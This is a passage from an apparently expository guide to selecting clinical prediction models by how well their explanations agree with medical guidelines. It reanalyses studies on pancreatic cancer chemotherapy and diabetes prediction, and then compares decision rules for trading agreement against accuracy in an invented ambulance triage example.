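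They also ran a chi-squared test to see whether compression changed the number of people in each predicted class by more than chance would explain. In a task about job applicants, the quantized network agreed with the original 97% of the time, but the test was still significant in eight of ten runs. Evidently, the few changes were mostly in one direction. The test compares only totals, so it finds no difference if one model flags 100 patients and another flags 100 entirely different patients. A team should therefore also check the rate of agreement.

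Checking how often any two shortlisted models disagree takes little work. If they disagree about 1% of patients, choosing between them by explanation will change very few decisions at the hospital where the team tested them, though it may still matter at another hospital.

### The pancreatic cancer study

In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) made the comparison using a real guideline and published enough detail for readers to repeat the calculation. They wanted to choose models by performance and by how well the models' reasoning matches human knowledge of the field.

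The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research programme, and covered 185 patients with pancreatic cancer, four of whom had incomplete records. Among the remaining 181 patients, 117 had received chemotherapy, and the models had to predict which ones. This target is a treatment decision, so it suits comparison with a guideline better than most prediction tasks do.

Each record had 158 features. The team removed those that were mostly empty or redundant and asked a panel of oncologists which of the rest were relevant, which left 27. It then made three sets:

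- **Minimum (5 features):** age, T (the extent of the tumour), N (spread to nearby lymph nodes), M (spread to distant organs) and stage, which summarizes T, N and M.
- **Recommended (14 features):** those the oncologists rated relevant or highly relevant, without three that depend on the treatment given.
- **Maximum (27 features):** all of them.

The maximum set adds back the three features that depend on treatment, including whether the therapy succeeded. Therapy success is rated "relevant" in the guideline reference, so a model could score higher on agreement by relying on an outcome that clinicians don't yet know when they choose the treatment.

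#### Turning the guideline into ranks

The researchers used the pancreatic adenocarcinoma guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. It consists of linked flowcharts, with no measure of how important each feature is for chemotherapy. The researchers traced the decisions that lead to chemotherapy, simplified them into one diagram and matched each decision to a feature. M represented whether the disease is metastatic, T whether a surgeon can remove the tumour, and N whether the cancer is locally advanced.

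They then graded each feature 1 (highly relevant), 2 (relevant) or 3 (barely relevant). Stage got a 1; T, N and M each got a 2; and age got a 3. The oncologists graded the features on the same scale.

#### Models and explainers

The team trained a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost on each set of features.

| Model | Minimum set | Recommended set | Maximum set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 66% | 57% | 62% |
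| Random forest | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| XGBoost | 66% | 54% | 59% |

These accuracies are low, since predicting chemotherapy for everyone would be right for 117 of the 181 patients, or 65%.

The researchers applied four explainers to each model: impurity-based importance, permutation importance, SHAP and LIME. LIME explains one patient at a time, so they ran it on every patient and kept the features that came up most often. They converted all the results into the same three grades and left a blank for features that were irrelevant according to an explainer. The paper does not give the cut-offs between grades.

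#### The calculation

To compare the lists, Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues used weighted Jaccard, with a weight of 3 for grade 1, 2 for grade 2, 1 for grade 3 and 0 for a blank. On the minimum set, with impurity-based importance, the weights are:

| | Age | Stage | T | N | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| XGBoost | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

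For XGBoost, the smaller values add up to 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 and the larger ones to 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. For the tree, the smaller values add up to 1 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6 and the larger ones add up to 11 again, so the score is 6/11, or 0.55.

Both models are 66% accurate, and XGBoost agrees much better with the guideline. This looks like exactly the situation in which a second criterion should decide. The other explainers also put XGBoost ahead on these five features:

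| Explainer | XGBoost | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity-based importance | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Permutation importance | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.73 | 0.50 |

XGBoost scores higher in 11 of 12 comparisons across all three feature sets. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues call its behaviour more "human" because it takes more information into account.

### Why the scores favour XGBoost

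Most of XGBoost's lead comes from the number of features it uses, as shuffling each model's weights among the features shows. XGBoost has one weight of 3 and four of 2, so only the position of the 3 affects its score. One shuffle in five puts the 3 on the stage feature and scores 0.91, and the rest score 0.75, for an average of 0.78. The tree's weights include two zeros, and its shuffles score between 0.42 and 0.70, with an average of 0.50. Shuffling destroys any connection with the guideline, but XGBoost still leads by nearly 0.3 on average, compared with 0.36 in the study.

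Neither result would pass a permutation test. XGBoost's 0.91 is the highest score its weights allow, but one shuffle in five reaches it, and half of the tree's shuffles score 0.55 or better. With SHAP, half of XGBoost's shuffles match or beat its 0.75. Five features with so many ties are too few for such a test to detect anything.

#### A ranking with no information

A list that gives all five features equal relevance, with weights of (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), scores 9/11, or 0.82, which is higher than XGBoost's score with SHAP. On the recommended set, a list of fourteen 2s scores 24/32, or 0.75, while the best score of either model is 0.63. Someone who knew nothing about pancreatic cancer could therefore have outscored both models by giving every feature the same weight.

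The random forest is a real example of this. The study left it out of the similarity calculation because it performed worse, but its score can be worked out from the published grades. With SHAP its weights are (2, 3, 1, 2, 2), which also gives 9/11, or 0.82, so the least accurate of the three models would have come first.

#### The penalty for using few features

A decision tree that uses only a few features gives every other feature a zero, and each zero lowers the score. On the recommended set, the guideline gives its top grade to four features. A tree that used exactly those four, each with full weight, would score only 12/28, or 0.43. XGBoost scored higher, at 0.63 with impurity-based importance and 0.50 with SHAP, even though both explainers gave age the top grade and the guideline reference rates it barely relevant.

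Whether sparseness is a fault depends on what the model leaves out. The tree ignores T and M but uses stage, which doctors work out from T, N and M, so it may well already have the information about distant spread. MCIR reports a separate group-level score for cases where related features are interchangeable. If stage, T, N and M count as one group with the highest weight of any member, the guideline becomes (1, 3) for age and extent of disease, and both models become (2, 3). Both models then get the same score, 4/5 or 0.80.

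Another option is to divide by the model's own weights instead of the larger values, which gives the share of the model's reliance that the guideline supports. This share is 10/11, or 0.91, for XGBoost and 6/7, or 0.86, for the tree. This version penalizes short models less but doesn't measure omissions, so a team that uses it should list the guideline features each model leaves out and ask a clinician whether any of them matter.

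#### A different explainer, a different winner

The twelfth comparison uses LIME on the recommended set, where the tree scores 0.27 and XGBoost 0.20. The models are the same as before, and only the explanation method has changed. LIME found only four relevant features in each model on this set, so XGBoost lost the advantage it gets from spreading importance across many features. A team that had chosen LIME in advance would have preferred the tree, which was also slightly more accurate on these features.

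The explainers in the study mostly agreed with each other, but the study did not test whether any of them described the models correctly. Its results therefore don't show whether LIME or the other three were right about XGBoost.

#### The guideline and the oncologists

The guideline reference and the oncologists' grades are both attempts to record the same medical knowledge. Their similarity is 0.75 on the minimum set, 0.82 on the recommended set and 0.63 on the maximum set. The researchers consider this high and attribute the variation to the subjectivity of grading. Among the five features, T is relevant in the guideline reference but barely relevant according to the oncologists, who rate M higher.

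XGBoost, at 0.91, scores as agreeing with the guideline more closely than the oncologists do, probably because the score favors middling grades and the oncologists used the whole scale. A model with 66% accuracy is unlikely to reflect the guideline better than a panel of cancer specialists.

The 0.82 is also uncertain. The paper prints the oncologists' grades twice, and the two versions differ for four of the 14 features. For example, how abnormal the tumour cells look is graded highly relevant in one version and barely relevant in the other. The second version gives the 0.82, and the first would give 0.71. Since an inconsistency in copying a table can move the score by 0.11, a difference of that size between models may not mean much.

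XGBoost still scores higher on the five features when the oncologists' grades replace the guideline as the reference, by 0.83 to 0.64 with impurity-based importance and by 0.69 to 0.50 with SHAP. The choice of reference affects the scores less than how the formula treats zeros does.

### What 181 patients and 66% accuracy can show

The study does not report how many patients it held out for testing. If it held out a fifth (36 people), 24 correct predictions would give 67%, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The data can't separate the tree from XGBoost, and can hardly separate either from the random forest or from predicting chemotherapy for everyone. The researchers also kept the most accurate settings for each model and mention no separate validation set, so even 66% may be too high.

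Weak models also produce weak explanations. In the decision tree, permutation importance is 0.118 ± 0.086 for stage and 0.050 ± 0.083 for age. The range for age includes zero, yet age received a grade of 2, the same as in XGBoost's list under impurity-based importance. The three-grade scale hides this uncertainty. A few different patients in the test set could have moved a feature up or down a grade. XGBoost's score would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.83 if its grade for age had been 1 instead of 2.

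Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the small number of cases and say it is not entirely relevant to their aim of developing a way to evaluate explanations. That is a reasonable defence of the method. They showed that a team can turn a flowchart guideline into grades and use them to score models and explainers on the same scale. Because they published the grades, others can find the faults in those scores. But accuracy matters more to the comparison than they suggest, because a hospital learns little from a model's agreement with a guideline if the model can barely predict anything.

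The study gives no good reason to prefer XGBoost to the tree for this decision. Such a reason would require a few thousand patients, models that clearly beat the 65% rule, and a score that is not highest for a list that grades every feature the same. A team can check the score before applying it to any model by running its formula on such a list and on a list with only the guideline's top features. If the first list scores higher, as it does here on the recommended set (0.75 to 0.43), the formula is measuring how widely a model spreads importance across features.

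## Scoring agreement when explanations are rules

A ranked list can show that a model relies on glucose, but not the level at which glucose starts to raise the model's predicted risk. Rules include that level, and many guidelines already consist of rules. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) compares two neural networks for predicting diabetes against a pair of rules about weight and blood glucose. It uses one score for the similarity of rules and a simpler one, relative accuracy, which needs no explainer because it compares only predictions.

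### The data, the rules and the two networks

The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, a common benchmark, has records of 768 women aged 21 or over from a population with a very high rate of diabetes. Each record has eight features: age, number of pregnancies, body mass index (BMI), diastolic blood pressure, skin thickness, a family history score, and the levels of glucose and insulin two hours into a glucose tolerance test, in which the patient drinks a measured dose of sugar. The networks predicted whether each woman would be diagnosed with diabetes within five years, and 35% of the women were. Almost half of the insulin values were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with the median.

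They took the following two rules as the clinical protocol:

- If BMI is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126 mg/dL, predict diabetes.
- If BMI is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100 mg/dL, predict no diabetes.

Most women fit neither rule. In *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Sirocchi and Montagna (2024) used the same data and rules and found that the rules cover about 34.5% of the women. Their figures imply that the first rule predicts diabetes for about 217 women, of whom 152 developed it, and that the second predicts no diabetes for about 48, none of whom developed it. The rules are therefore right for roughly 200 women and wrong for about 65, and they make no prediction for the other 503.

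Both networks had the same design, with two hidden layers. The data-only network learned in the usual way, by reducing its loss. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If a woman develops diabetes and the network had predicted a 60% risk, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

For the knowledge-weighted network, Sirocchi and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1 + α whenever one of the rules applied to a woman and classified her correctly. With α = 1.5, the loss of 0.51 becomes 1.28, so misclassifying her counts for more in training. Women whom the rules misclassify or don't cover keep their normal loss. This design is sensible because it doesn't reward the network for copying the rules' mistakes.

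The researchers tried values of α from 0.5 to 4. They divided the data into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test set. They did this with ten different divisions, which gave 100 networks of each kind.

### Relative accuracy

Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy on the patients whom the protocol classifies correctly. If the protocol classifies 200 women correctly and the model classifies 180 of them correctly, the model's relative accuracy is 0.90.

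Sirocchi and colleagues argue that a hospital may reject a more accurate model if it fails on patients whom the existing protocol handles well, partly because of liability. Overall accuracy can hide such failures. A model that corrects 30 of the protocol's mistakes and makes 20 new ones is right for 10 more patients overall, but it leaves 20 patients worse off than under the protocol. Relative accuracy counts those 20 errors and does not penalize a model for departing from the protocol where the protocol is wrong.

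A bad model can easily get a high score, though. A model that predicted diabetes for everyone except the 48 women whom the second rule clears would have a relative accuracy of 1 but an ordinary accuracy of (268 + 48) / 768, or 41%. Sirocchi and colleagues recognize that the score ignores patients whom the protocol misclassifies or doesn't cover, and they report the score alongside the usual measures.

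### Comparing rules interval by interval

The similarity score takes five steps:

1. Extract rules from each network. The researchers trained a small decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions and turned each path through the tree into a rule.
2. Collect every threshold that appears in any of the rules, and use the thresholds to cut each feature into intervals.
3. Write each rule as a list of ones and zeros. An interval gets a 1 if the rule allows values in it and a 0 if not. If a rule doesn't mention a feature, all of that feature's intervals get a 1.
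4. For each patient, find the rule that applies to her in each set.
5. Compare the lists for those rules, and average the result over all patients.

Suppose a woman of 45 has a BMI of 34 and a glucose level of 150. The first guideline rule applies to her. So does rule A, "glucose above 121.5 and BMI above 29.1", which Sirocchi and Montagna extracted from one of their networks. Rule B, "glucose above 140 and age above 40", is invented and comes from another model. All three predict diabetes. Leaving out every other rule, the lists are:

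| Interval | Guideline | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose up to 121.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose 121.5–126 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Glucose 126–140 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Glucose above 140 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BMI up to 29.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BMI 29.1–30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BMI above 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age up to 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Age above 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest comparison, called XNOR, is the share of rows in which two lists match. Rule A matches the guideline in seven of the nine rows (0.78) and rule B in five (0.56). Jaccard similarity ignores rows where both lists have a 0, and gives 5/7 (0.71) for rule A and 3/7 (0.43) for rule B. Sirocchi and colleagues also used cosine similarity and the related Dice similarity, but they prefer XNOR because what a rule excludes matters as much as what it allows.

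The example also shows that the score does not measure how far a rule's thresholds are from the guideline's. Rule A's thresholds are very close to the guideline's, yet it loses credit for two rows. If its glucose threshold were 80 instead of 121.5, the rule would flag almost every woman with a high BMI, but the table would have the same ones and zeros and the score would still be 0.78. Sirocchi and colleagues plan to weight the intervals by their length or by the number of patients in them, which would largely solve this.

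A model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Without rule B, there would be no age rows and no threshold at 140, and rule A would match the guideline in four of six rows, or 0.67. Teams should therefore score all their candidates together and not compare the results with scores from another project.

Finally, the lists leave out what each rule predicts, so two rules with the same conditions but opposite conclusions would get a perfect score. To address this, the researchers repeated the comparison on only the women for whom the protocol and both networks were right.

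### Results

The main results are for α = 1.5. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

| Measure | Data-only network | Knowledge-weighted network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Recall | 0.599 | 0.689 |
| Precision | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 |
| Relative accuracy, women with diabetes | 0.873 | 0.954 |
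| Relative accuracy, healthy women | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the differences in recall, precision and relative accuracy were statistically significant. Among 768 women, the knowledge-weighted network would identify about 24 more of those who develop diabetes and raise about 22 more false alarms.

The rules extracted from the knowledge-weighted network were also closer to the protocol than those from the data-only network. This held for all four similarity measures, for every rule-set size from 2 to 12, and when the comparison included only correct predictions. In sets of more than five rules, the rules also varied less across the 100 knowledge-weighted networks than across the data-only networks, so the explanations depended less on which women were in the training data.

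Sirocchi and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't settle which network is better, and that relative accuracy makes the knowledge-weighted one preferable overall.

### What the comparison proves

The knowledge-weighted network was trained to improve the property that relative accuracy measures. Its loss gave extra weight to women whom the rules classify correctly, and relative accuracy is the share of such women whom the network also classifies correctly. The women in the test set were not in the training data, so the result shows that the training worked and that the score reflects the effect, which is useful to know about a new score. But it is weak evidence that the network is better for patients, because the score would probably have risen even if the rules were poor.

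The rule similarity is slightly stronger evidence, because the loss doesn't refer directly to the rules' conditions. But the women given extra weight all lie on one side or the other of the rules' thresholds, so it isn't surprising that the network's own boundaries are nearby.

#### More weight on diabetes

The extra weight also changed the balance between the two outcomes, because 152 of the 200 women whom the rules classify correctly had diabetes. With α = 1.5, each of the 200 counts 2.5 times as much as any other woman, which raises the share of the total weight on women with diabetes from 35% to 46%. A network trained this way will predict diabetes more often, even if it learns nothing about BMI or glucose from the rules.

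Sirocchi and Montagna trained a network without rules, giving extra weight to every woman with diabetes. It had a recall of 0.746, a precision of 0.634 and an accuracy of 0.752. The comparison is rough because the network's design and training also differed in other ways, but it suggests that a team can get the higher recall without using medical knowledge. A fairer control for the main study would give the same extra weight to 152 women with diabetes and 48 healthy women chosen at random. Any remaining advantage in agreement would come from the rules.

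Lowering the threshold at which the data-only network predicts diabetes would also raise its recall, and probably its relative accuracy. The AUROC would normally show whether the two networks differ in more than their thresholds. But the AUROCs in the paper (0.724 and 0.747) are identical to the balanced accuracies, which are averages of sensitivity and specificity. The researchers therefore seem to have calculated the AUROCs from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, so these values can't be used to rule out that the networks differ only in their thresholds.

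#### Women to whom neither rule applies

Relative accuracy covers about 200 of the 768 women, and rule similarity covers about 265. Neither score depends on what a network does with the other 503, even though a hospital has the most reason to want a model for those patients.

The knowledge-weighted network identified 24 additional women with diabetes. The first rule already flags about 12 of them. The rest must fit neither rule, since the second rule never cleared anyone who developed diabetes. Identifying these women is arguably the more valuable half of the improvement, but relative accuracy doesn't count them. About 116 women with diabetes fit neither rule, and of the six kinds of model Sirocchi and Montagna tested on this group, only the decision tree identified more than half of them. A team using relative accuracy should report performance separately for patients the protocol covers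 and those it doesn't.

The two rules are also surprisingly accurate by themselves. If women who fit neither rule count as healthy, the rules' accuracy is 0.764, about the same as either network's, though their recall is lower, at 0.567. Their relative accuracy is 1 by definition, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy and relative accuracy would have no reason to use a network.

#### Approximate rules

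The rules in the comparison only approximate the networks. They reproduced the networks' predictions with an accuracy above 0.85, which means they could differ from a network's predictions for up to 15% of the women, or 115. The knowledge-weighted network flags only about 46 more women than the data-only network, so the rules' error could be larger than the difference they are supposed to explain.

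Even rules that matched every prediction could use glucose when the network relies on insulin, if the two rise together as urea and creatinine do in the kidney example. The result held for 11 sizes of rule set, which makes a fluke less likely, but all the rule sets came from the same extraction method. Sirocchi and colleagues plan to try other methods. A team could also alter glucose levels in the records, as in a removal test, to check the thresholds in the extracted rules.

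### A fasting threshold for a two-hour test

Sirocchi and colleagues describe the protocol as well grounded, but its thresholds belong to a different blood test. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), 126 mg/dL is the threshold for diabetes when a patient has fasted for at least eight hours. The dataset instead contains two-hour values from a glucose tolerance test, for which the diabetes threshold is 200 mg/dL and values from 140 to 199 indicate prediabetes. A woman with a BMI of 32 and a two-hour glucose level of 130 has a normal test result, but the first rule predicts that she will develop diabetes.

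Machine learning researchers Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues (2010) wrote the rules for *Online Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*, using statements on a US National Institutes of Health website, to test whether simple advice helps a model learn faster. The page they cite is a leaflet for patients, NDIC's *Am I at Risk for Type 2 Diabetes?*, and its 2008 version gives no glucose threshold. Another official leaflet, *Diabetes Risk Factors*, lists 100 and 126 as fasting values next to 140 and 200 for the two-hour test, so somebody probably read the wrong column.

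The first rule is still a fair predictor. About 70% of the women it flags developed diabetes, compared with 35% of all the women, and the American Diabetes Association notes that risk rises continuously and extends below the prediabetes range. But the rule is a pattern from one dataset, not a clinical protocol. A network that classed glucose as high-risk starting at 140, in line with the actual criteria, would get a lower similarity score than one that started at 126.

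The rules also leave out risk factors that the leaflet includes. The leaflet describes family history as a strong risk factor, lists high blood pressure, and advises anyone aged 45 or older to consider a test. The dataset has all three features, but a network whose rules use age or family history tends to get a lower similarity score because the protocol has no conditions on them. Two clinicians writing the reference independently, as described earlier, would probably have noticed both problems.

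### Training towards an agreement score

Developers can have good reasons to build a guideline into a model. Kunapuli and colleagues trained models on only 200 of the women, one at a time, and found that a model with the two rules reached good accuracy sooner than models without them. When a hospital has few records, a sound guideline can supply information missing from them.

Training models to agree with a guideline has a drawback, which is that the agreement score loses much of its value as evidence. A high score supports a model only to the extent that good models get high scores more often than bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of good models and 20% of bad ones score high when developers ignore the guideline in training. A high score then multiplies the odds that a model is good by 4. If developers train for agreement, and 95% of good models and 90% of bad ones now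 score high, a high score multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The training may also have improved some of the bad models, but the score can no longer show which ones.

Such training could raise the station model's score without making it safer. Suppose its developers gave extra weight to seriously injured patients with a systolic pressure below 90. The model could learn to flag all of them, which would give it a perfect relative accuracy for that rule. But only 19% of seriously injured patients have pressure that low, and the model could still use the ambulance station for the other 81%.

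Putting more weight on agreement eventually makes predictions worse. In the diabetes study, accuracy was best with α between 1 and 1.5 and fell below that of the data-only network once α exceeded 2, while relative accuracy kept rising. At α = 4, the 200 women whom the rules get right make up 26% of the group but carry 64% of the weight in training. A team that set α by relative accuracy alone would get a less accurate network than if it had ignored the rules. The paper also mentions no separate validation set for choosing α, so the results at 1.5 may be slightly inflated.

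The effect of the rules also depends on how developers add them. Sirocchi and Montagna built them into a network as a fixed module, which raised recall from 0.746 to 0.783 and left accuracy about the same. When they forced a decision tree to start with the two rules, its accuracy fell from 0.721 to 0.676.

They then extracted new rules from a network that already contained the protocol, and added them to the protocol for the next network. One new rule predicts diabetes for women with a BMI above 40.75 even if their glucose is 121.5 or lower. The rule was correct for only 12 of the 33 women it covered, but adding it raised recall from 0.787 to 0.825. This may be a good way to build a model, but the enlarged protocol can't serve as a guideline reference, because later networks would score higher for agreeing with an earlier network.

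A similar problem arises when the method corrects the guideline. In *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik warn that imperfect expert advice can lead to poorer models, and they propose a method that refines the advice during training. If a team scored the model against the refined advice, agreement could rise simply because the advice had been changed to fit the data, so the team has to score the model against the guideline as the clinicians wrote it.

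A team can keep some of the score's value by training on one part of the reference and scoring on another. For diabetes, developers could train with the rules on BMI and glucose, then check whether the predicted risk rises with age and family history. The team should also ask each candidate's supplier whether a guideline was used in training. If one candidate was trained with a guideline and another was not, a difference in their agreement scores may reflect only that difference in training.

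In *Neuro-symbolic AI for Supporting Chronic Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring* (2025), Magnini, Ciatto, Sirocchi, Montagna and colleagues examined models with built-in rules on several medical datasets. They measured predictive performance and adherence to the protocol, and deliberately degraded the data or the rules to test how well the models coped. They report improvements on several clinically relevant measures. Degrading the rules is particularly useful because if agreement stays high while performance on patients falls, the model is following the guideline even when the guideline is wrong.

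Some newer systems avoid extraction by making the model a set of rules. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes clinical rules as code, using medical knowledge and statistics from the data, and then revises them based on their performance on validation patients. In one case, the first version flagged almost everyone, and the system settled on the tenth version. As with other readable models, a team could compare these rules directly with a guideline.

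These systems can still be trained towards agreement, though less obviously. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a language model to propose rules with round, clinically meaningful thresholds, such as a heart rate of at least 100, and then to play a clinical expert and review proposed rules for clinical plausibility. Rules that pass this review will tend to look reasonable to anyone who later checks them against a guideline, whether or not they predict well in a new hospital.

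## Weighing agreement against accuracy and recording the decision

The team needs a rule for combining each candidate model's agreement score with its predictive performance. Different sensible rules can lead to different choices from the same figures, so the team should choose its rule, and decide how much performance it is willing to lose, before it sees any scores.

### Three models and 10,000 patients

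Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ambulance service tests three models on 10,000 injured patients, 500 of whom turn out to be seriously injured. Each percentage point drop in sensitivity then means five more missed patients. The service sets the thresholds so that each model wrongly flags 3,800 of the other 9,500 patients. The models' errors therefore differ only in how many serious injuries they miss.

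- The **sensor model** relies heavily on exhaled carbon dioxide, which the guideline panel called promising but left out.
- The **postcode model** relies mainly on vital signs, but 12% of its total importance falls on the patient's postcode. The clinicians listed postcode under "should not matter" because it largely determines which ambulance station responds.
- The **checklist model** relies almost entirely on the guideline's own criteria.

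| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Missed patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.87 | 90% | 50 | 0.45 |
| Postcode | 0.86 | 88% | 60 | 0.70 |
| Checklist | 0.84 | 84% | 80 | 0.85 |

Five decision rules give these results:

| Rule | Chosen model |
|---|---|
| Highest AUROC | Sensor |
| AUROC within 0.02 of the best, then highest agreement | Postcode |
| Highest average of AUROC and agreement | Checklist |
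| Drop any model that another beats on both scores | None dropped |
| Veto models that rely on postcode, then highest AUROC | Sensor |

Each model wins under at least one rule, so a team that picked its rule afterwards could justify any of them.

### Shortlisting by performance

Kamal and colleagues recommend filtering models by performance and then ranking those that remain by agreement. This method ignores performance differences within the tolerance and excludes any model outside it, so the choice of model depends largely on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, the postcode model is chosen. At 0.03 the checklist model joins the shortlist and ranks first, and at 0.005 only the sensor model is left.

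Within the shortlist, a tiny lead in agreement outweighs any remaining difference in performance. The team would choose a model with an agreement score of 0.71 over one with 0.70, even if the first model missed ten more patients. The team can avoid this by treating such small differences in agreement as ties.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies AUROC by a weight w, multiplies agreement by 1 − w, and adds the two. The weight fixes how much agreement can make up for a lower AUROC. Equal weights count a point of agreement as much as a point of AUROC, which serves patients poorly. The three AUROCs span only 0.03 while the agreement scores span 0.40, so agreement largely determines the ranking. The checklist model scores highest until w reaches 0.88, and the sensor model scores highest only when w is above 0.96.

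Rescaling both scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1 is not a reliable fix, because adding a model that nobody would use can change the winner. With equal weights, the postcode model now wins with 0.65, and the other two get 0.50 each. If someone adds a fourth model with an AUROC of 0.70 and an agreement score of 0.50, the original three AUROCs move close together on the new scale, and the checklist model wins with 0.91.

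In *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025), Yang, Liao and colleagues used a weighted sum on real data. Their models predicted heart attack and stroke within five years for 9,635 people with type 2 diabetes, of whom 880 had a heart attack and 197 had a stroke. The framework's three stages are assessing the models, selecting one, and then explaining it.

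The second criterion was fairness between groups of patients, scored as 1 minus the largest relative gap between a group's AUROC and the overall AUROC. For example, one heart attack model had an AUROC of 0.689 for men and 0.704 overall, which gives 1 − 0.015/0.704, or 0.98.

For heart attack, a form of logistic regression came first at most weights. For stroke, Yang and colleagues report that a small decision tree came first when the weight on accuracy was at most 0.2, logistic regression from 0.25 to 0.6, and a random forest from 0.65. They chose logistic regression, assuming that users want a balance. However, their tables don't support that order of winners. The tree has a lower fairness score for men and women than logistic regression (0.928 against 0.961), and with equal weights the random forest scores higher than logistic regression (0.87 against 0.84).

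The rule would also rank a model that predicted no strokes above every candidate, at every weight. That model would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of the patients had a stroke, and its AUROC would be 0.5 for every group, which gives it a perfect fairness score. Models therefore need to meet a minimum standard of performance before a weighted sum is used to rank them, whatever the second criterion is. Explanations played no part in the selection, because Yang and colleagues explained only the models they had already selected.

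### Keeping unbeaten models

Another rule drops a model only if some other candidate beats it on both performance and agreement. It would drop a fourth model with an AUROC of 0.85 and an agreement score of 0.60, because the postcode model is better on both. This rule needs no weights, so it is a good way to shorten a long list.

It often leaves several models, as it does here, and someone still has to choose among them. It can also keep models that predict very poorly. A model with an AUROC of 0.60 would be kept if its agreement score were 0.95, because no other model has an agreement score that high.

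### Vetoes

A veto rejects any model that relies on a forbidden factor or treats a danger sign as protective. In the example, it rejects the postcode model despite its respectable agreement score but allows the sensor model, which has the lowest score.

The rule depends on the explainer being faithful and the clinicians being sure of their list. It also needs a threshold, because most features get a little importance by chance. The team might reject a model if more than 5% of its importance falls on forbidden factors, or if changing only the postcode alters more than 1% of its classifications. A model within these limits may still get the information in the postcode from another input, such as the journey time to hospital.

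Reversed directions need more care because the pattern may actually be in the records, as it was with asthma. The clinicians have to decide whether acting on it would be dangerous. If every candidate has the same dangerous pattern, a veto rejects them all, while none of the other rules would.

It is probably safest to apply the veto first, then a performance tolerance, and to use agreement only to choose among the models that remain. With a tolerance of 0.02, this procedure selects the sensor model without using agreement.

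### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.02 is a round number with no clinical meaning. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) defines competing models as those whose error on test data is within ε of the lowest, and leaves the choice of ε to the user. The team can base the tolerance on a statistical test or on harm to patients.

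#### A statistical test

The models classify the same patients, so comparing them depends on the patients they classify differently. Suppose the sensor model catches 25 seriously injured patients whom the postcode model misses, and the postcode model catches 15 whom the sensor model misses. McNemar's test divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their sum, which gives 10/√40, or 1.6. Only values above 1.96 are significant at the 5% level, so the two models count as tied. If the sensor model catches 45 such patients whom the checklist model misses, and the checklist model catches 15 whom the sensor model misses, the result is 30/√60, or 3.9, and the checklist model is eliminated.

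The weakness of this method is that less data makes it more lenient. With a tenth as many patients and the same proportions, the checklist model's result would be 1.2, and the model would count as tied even though it misses 30 more patients in every 10,000.

The postcode model missed ten more patients than the sensor model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 fewer to 22 more. If the clinicians would accept up to 25 extra misses, they can regard the two models as equivalent, but if they would accept at most 15, they can't yet. The interval for the checklist model is 15 to 45 extra misses, so it fails under either limit.

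#### Harm to patients

The clinicians still have to decide how many extra misses to accept, which depends on what the hospital gains in return. Suppose they fear that a new type of carbon dioxide sensor would make the sensor model miss 50 more patients per 10,000, without affecting the checklist model. The checklist model already misses 30 more per 10,000 than the sensor model. If the new sensor would arrive at once, choosing the checklist model reduces the expected number of missed patients only if the chance of that arrival is above 30/50, or 60%. If it would arrive halfway through the model's period of use, the checklist model would be expected to prevent at most 25 misses per 10,000, which would not make up for its 30 extra misses even if the change were certain.

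In this case the service would do better to keep the sensor model and test it again before anyone replaces the sensors. More generally, clinicians have little reason to accept extra missed patients for the sake of agreement unless they can name a failure that agreement would protect against and say roughly how likely it is.

### Other ways to break a tie

#### Net benefit

The three models raise the same number of false alarms only because the example was built that way. If clinicians would accept up to 49 false alarms to find one serious injury (a risk threshold of 2%), avoiding 49 false alarms is worth as much as finding one more patient. If the postcode model raised 3,300 false alarms instead of 3,800, the 500 avoided would be worth as much as finding about 10 more patients (500/49), which would offset the ten extra patients it misses. The team should therefore calculate net benefit before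 it declares a tie.

#### Limited capacity

Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, propose two criteria for models that perform about equally well. One of them, intervention efficiency, applies when staff can act on only a fixed number of patients. It divides the number of true cases they would find using the model by the number they would find by picking patients at random:

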